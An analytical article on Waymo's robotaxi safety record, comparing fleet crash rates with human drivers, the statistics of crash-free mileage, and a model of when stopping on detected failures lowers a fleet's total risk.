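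Regulators need data on stops to tell whether stopping or driving on is safer. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that the draft regulation did not require manufacturers to report conflicts with other traffic while a car stands in its mitigated risk condition. Without such reports, regulators will struggle to estimate S for a live lane, a shoulder or a kerb.

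## What fleet crash data say about the remaining risk and the value of stopping

On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars have about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to both the company's figures and an independent study. Neither comparison includes freeways, where the cars have repeatedly entered closed lanes. The figures also combine the harm from driving on with the harm from stopping, so they can't show whether the cars should stop more or less often.

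### Crash rates on city streets

Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data page. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
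|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The rounded figures imply that Waymo's cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, and that human drivers would have been in about 58. Because there were only three crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from roughly 85 to 99 per cent.

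A study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. Companies long had to report almost any contact involving a driverless car, while human drivers rarely report a scratch. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They set aside 78 per cent of the 736 crashes they assessed across all companies. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024:

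rate ratio = 1.28 per million miles / 4.06 per million miles = 0.32

The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's cars had 60 to 75 per cent fewer crashes. They also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

The study is not fully independent of Waymo. It uses mileage data available only from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist of research methods with the company's researchers. But they classified the crashes and calculated the crash rates for human drivers themselves.

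Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88 per cent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

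### How much the human benchmark matters

The size of the cars' safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Waymo weights its figure towards the dense streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland.

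With the same correction for unreported crashes, the IIHS rate is about 1.9. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 64 per cent below that and 90 per cent below its preferred benchmark, so its cars do better under either one. The comparison with the IIHS rate is rough because the two sources cover different years. Waymo has a good reason to compare its cars with people driving on the same streets, but its larger percentages depend on that adjustment.

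Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car as safe as a careful person. And 31 of the 64 Waymos in their sample were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments are down by about as much as injury crashes.

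Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, rightly objects that crash data on automated cars are much harder to sort through than human drivers' data. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents before they could begin. The fleet's small size is less of a problem than it seems. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the IIHS comparison, but the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller automated fleet. Waymo calculates that once the human sample exceeds 100 million miles, adding more hardly narrows the confidence interval.

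This applies only to Waymo, because no other company publishes mileage that researchers can use. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers, which doesn't require mileage. The comparison can show which types make up a larger share of driverless crashes than of human ones, but not how often any type happens.

### Why the average says little about closed lanes

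Both comparisons exclude freeways, so neither covers any of the 24 known entries into closed freeway lanes and ramps in 2026. Waymo excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles there. Teoh and colleagues exclude them because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the years they studied.

Including freeways would not have changed the averages much. An entry that ends without a collision does not raise the crash rate, however dangerous it was. Even if one entry in ten had caused a serious injury, Waymo's total would have risen from three serious-injury crashes to between five and six, still about 91 per cent below the 58 that human drivers would have had.

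*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is fair per mile driven. But the failure rate per closure matters more to a road worker, and it can't be worked out from Waymo's recall reports. People also drive into work zones, so a fair comparison would need their rate too.

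### What a record without crashes can prove

When a fleet has had no crashes of some kind, its true rate may still be above zero. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in N miles is:

P(no crashes) = e^(−rN)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3:

upper bound ≈ 3 / N

Waymo reports no crashes with serious injury or death in three of its cities. The table shows the formula's results for those cities, again per million miles.

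| City | Million miles | Crashes expected at human rate | Upper bound for Waymo | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer serious crashes there than human drivers. The evidence from Austin is barely sufficient. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15 per cent of the time. In June, Waymo cited Atlanta as a clear illustration of robust performance in a new city. Its fleet had then driven 5.4 million miles there, over which human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes on average and a 30 per cent chance of having none. Waymo had better evidence on less severe crashes in Atlanta, because those crashes are common enough to compare.

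Fatal crashes are rarer still. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in one per 45 million miles on city streets, which would be about six over the total distance Waymo's cars have driven. If Waymo's cars had been in two, their rate would not be clearly below the human rate. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the same arithmetic in *Driving to Safety* to calculate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US average. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night would have needed about 12 years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Waymo's cars now drive that distance in about 16 months.

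Even with larger fleets, the risk in rare scenes is still hard to measure. To show that Waymo's cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 freeway closures, they would have to encounter about 3,000 different closures without entering any. Passing the same cones 3,000 times would test the software on only one scene. This estimate also assumes that the risk stays constant, but each software update may change it. Waymo combines all its software versions in its crash figures because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare.

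### Does fixing known scenes help with new ones?

Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco power cut, has long argued that the long tail limits how much a developer can gain by fixing failures one at a time. "Edge cases are never going away", as *Weekly News* quotes him. The argument depends on how the remaining risk is spread over different kinds of scene:

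rate of failures = number of unfixed kinds × rate of each kind

Two hypothetical fleets each fail 10 times per million miles. The first fails in 10 kinds of scene and meets each kind once per million miles. After 50 million miles, its engineers have almost certainly seen all 10, and if they fix them, the failures stop. The second fails in 100,000 kinds of scene, each of which occurs once in 10 billion miles. After the same distance, its engineers have seen about 500 failures, nearly all different, and fixing every one lowers the rate from 10 to 9.95 per million miles.

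The main weakness in the argument is its assumption that a fix works for only one kind of scene. If each of the 500 fixes also enabled the software to handle 100 related kinds, the rate could fall by up to half. Developers hope that models that reason about unfamiliar scenes will generalise in this way, but how well fixes generalise has to be measured.

Waymo's repeat failures seem at first to support Koopman. His June 2026 article, *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, lists three problems (flooded roads, school buses and freeway construction) for which Waymo made a quick fix, kept operating and then had further incidents. He asked whether a move to end-to-end machine learning had made such fixes harder. The 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn happened after he wrote the article and after a fuller software remedy.

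But under the long-tail argument, new kinds of failure should keep appearing, and Waymo already knew about this kind. The fixes may have been poor. Or "a closed freeway lane" may be thousands of different scenes to the software, with different cones, lighting and traffic, so each fix covered only a few of them. The second explanation fits Koopman's argument well, but choosing between them would require Waymo's logs.

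The school-bus record is more encouraging. The 19 violations in Austin came at an average of 1.5 a week, according to a school district letter that NHTSA published. By mid-January 2026 the total had reached only 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, although the winter holidays account for part of the slowdown. If the lack of citations since March reflects the cars' behaviour and not just enforcement, Waymo reduced a known problem after more than one attempt.

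The evidence that overall crash rates are improving is mixed. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But the 2023 rate is based on 16 crashes, and a rough confidence interval for the ratio of the 2024 rate to the 2023 rate runs from 0.38 to 1.18, so there may have been no real change. The injury crash rate fell further, from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles. Chance is a less likely explanation for that drop, but Waymo also drove a larger share of its miles outside Phoenix in 2024, which may account for some of it. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because it put more cars on the road.

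In Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, both at 170 million miles and at 271 million. If the reduction had been 90 per cent over the latest 100 million miles, the overall figure would have risen to about 85 per cent. The reduction in serious-injury crashes did rise, from 92 to 95 per cent. The rounded figures imply three such crashes at both dates and none in between, though Waymo may still be waiting for some police reports. At the earlier rate, the cars would go 100 million miles without a serious-injury crash about one time in six.

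These totals are a poor test of the long tail of rare failures. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes. Most of the crash rate therefore depends on what other drivers do, and Waymo could halve the number of scenes its cars misread without changing that rate much. A direct test would track whether failures of a kind the company had never recorded before become less frequent per million miles, but no company publishes that figure.

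### When stopping lowers a fleet's total risk

The rule for a single decision compares the danger of driving on with the danger of stopping. A fleet operator also has to count all the times its cars stop for nothing. The harm of driving on (C), the share of it that a stop prevents (e) and the harm of each stop (S) carry over from the single-decision rule. The fleet calculation adds three more quantities:

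- L is the number of scenes per million miles that the car can't handle.
- d is the share of those scenes in which the car detects the problem and stops.
- f is the number of false stops per million miles.

If the cars never stop, the expected harm per million miles is L·C. Stopping removes L·d·e·C of it but adds the harm of every stop, warranted or not:

harm with stopping = L·C − L·d·e·C + (L·d + f)·S

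Stopping therefore lowers the total when:

L·d·e·C > (L·d + f)·S

Dividing both sides by (L·d + f)·e·C gives a more familiar form:

L·d / (L·d + f) > S / (e·C)

A stopping policy is worthwhile when the share of stops that are warranted (the left side) exceeds the safe-stop threshold p* for a single decision (the right side).

The table uses invented values, with d = 0.8, e = 0.9 and C = 1 throughout.

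| L | f | S | Harm if cars never stop | Harm with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.02 | 10 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.38 |

In the first row, about 14 per cent of stops are warranted, well above the threshold of 2.2 per cent, and stopping removes most of the harm. In the second row, better recognition has cut the scenes the system can't handle from 10 to 1. The fleet is much safer, but only 1.6 per cent of its stops are now warranted, and it would be safer still if its cars never stopped. With these values, stopping reduces harm only if L is above about 1.4.

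Better recognition thus weakens the case for stopping unless the fleet also improves in some other way, such as making fewer or less harmful false stops. At L = 1, stopping is worthwhile only if false stops fall below about 35 per million miles. In the third row, they fall to 5. In the last row, they stay at 50, but each does a tenth of the harm, for instance because the cars stop on a shoulder instead of in a live lane.

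False stops may well fall along with L, because software that correctly interprets a row of cones should be less likely to stop for a single cone on the verge. But d may fall too, because engineers tend to fix the failures they can detect, and the remaining scenes may be those the car misreads with confidence. If d drops to 0.4 in the second row, the harm with stopping rises to 1.65.

If Koopman is right that the long tail makes L fall slowly, stopping will remain worthwhile for years even with many false stops. If fixes generalise well, manufacturers will soon have to cut false stops or find better stopping places to justify the same stopping policy.

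### Which of these quantities anyone has measured

Waymo's crash rate on city streets roughly measures the total harm with stopping, plus ordinary crashes unrelated to misread scenes. The rate doesn't show the six quantities separately, and the public evidence on each is limited.

| Quantity | Closest public evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| L, scenes beyond the car | 24 closed-lane and ramp entries in 2026 | Freeway miles and closures passed correctly |
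| d, share detected | A third to a half in some real-road tests | Results for driverless fleets |
| f, false stops | 1,593 long stops during one power cut | Ordinary days, and which stops were needless |
| C, harm from driving on | No collisions in the 11 autumn entries | Too few entries to estimate the danger |
| e, share a stop prevents | Simulations and closed-course tests | Results from real edge cases |
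| S, harm per stop | Crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind | The number of stops |

The invented values are far too high for city streets. If C = 1 stands for one serious-injury crash, even the lowest total in the table is more than 30 times Waymo's actual rate of about 0.01 per million miles. The comparison between the rows still holds, because dividing C and S by the same number divides every total by that number.

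The crash data put a rough limit on the harm from stops. Waymo lists 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 expected at the human rate. This is the smallest reduction for any crash type with a statistically significant result, and these crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Even if all of them had followed unexpected stops, such stops would have caused about 0.32 rear-end injury crashes per million miles. The true figure must be lower, since cars also get hit while waiting at red lights.

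Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymos struck another vehicle twice and other vehicles struck them 13 times. Waymos were hit at a rate 40 per cent below that of human drivers, but the confidence interval for the ratio (0.35 to 1.03) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. This rate may have fallen less than others because of unexpected stops, or because a car has little control over the driver behind it.

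Waymo states that its figures include collisions with its stopped cars, but they include only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. They leave out a crash in which a driver swerves around a stationary robotaxi and hits a cyclist, as well as any harm from a delayed ambulance. These omissions make S look smaller than it is.

### How safe is safe enough?

The most common standard is that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers on average. Waymo's cars meet it for injury crashes on city streets. The argument for this standard is strong because each crash avoided is a real benefit. Waymo also cites RAND modelling in which deploying moderately safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited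 scale".

A stricter analysis would compare the cars with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo uses a model of such a driver when it tests collision avoidance, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for one because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

ISO 21448, the industry's standard for functional insufficiencies, divides hazardous scenes into known and unknown ones. Developers must reduce the risk in the known scenes to a reasonable level and make a serious effort to find the unknown ones. A good average crash record does not excuse an unreasonable risk in a scene the developer knows about. Waymo likewise says that its crash comparison does not establish that its cars are safe enough, and that it makes that claim separately, in a safety case meant to demonstrate the "absence of unreasonable risk".

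By November 2026, closed freeway lanes were plainly a known scene. California's motor vehicle department in effect applied this kind of test when it barred Waymo from freeways over what it called "recurrent incursions", even though the company's city crash rates were excellent. The test's weakness is that someone has to decide how broadly to define a scene. A definition as broad as "driving at night" can hide failures at lane closures behind a good average, while one as narrow as a single arrangement of cones makes every failure count as new, so none is ever recorded in a known scene.

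A third standard is that no group of people should end up worse off. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that ratio came from three crashes, and its confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's newer data, which cover more than five times the distance, there were 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate. Pedestrians and motorcyclists also do much better. The two sets of data use different benchmarks, but together they make it unlikely that cyclists as a group are worse off.

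The risk to road workers is harder to assess because no public source gives the rate at which human drivers or driverless cars endanger them. Unions and road workers' associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews because workers often avoid accidents by making eye contact with a driver or signalling to one, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

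These standards can lead to different decisions about the same policy. In the second row of the fleet table, stopping raises the total harm from 1 to 1.30, so a manufacturer that cares only about the average should turn stopping off. But stopping cuts the harm in scenes the car can't handle from 1 to 0.28. If those scenes are known, such as closed lanes, the manufacturer has a reason under ISO 21448 to keep the stops. The other 1.02 of harm then falls largely on the drivers behind, who had nothing to do with the car's mistake and may be worse off than if a person had been driving the car.
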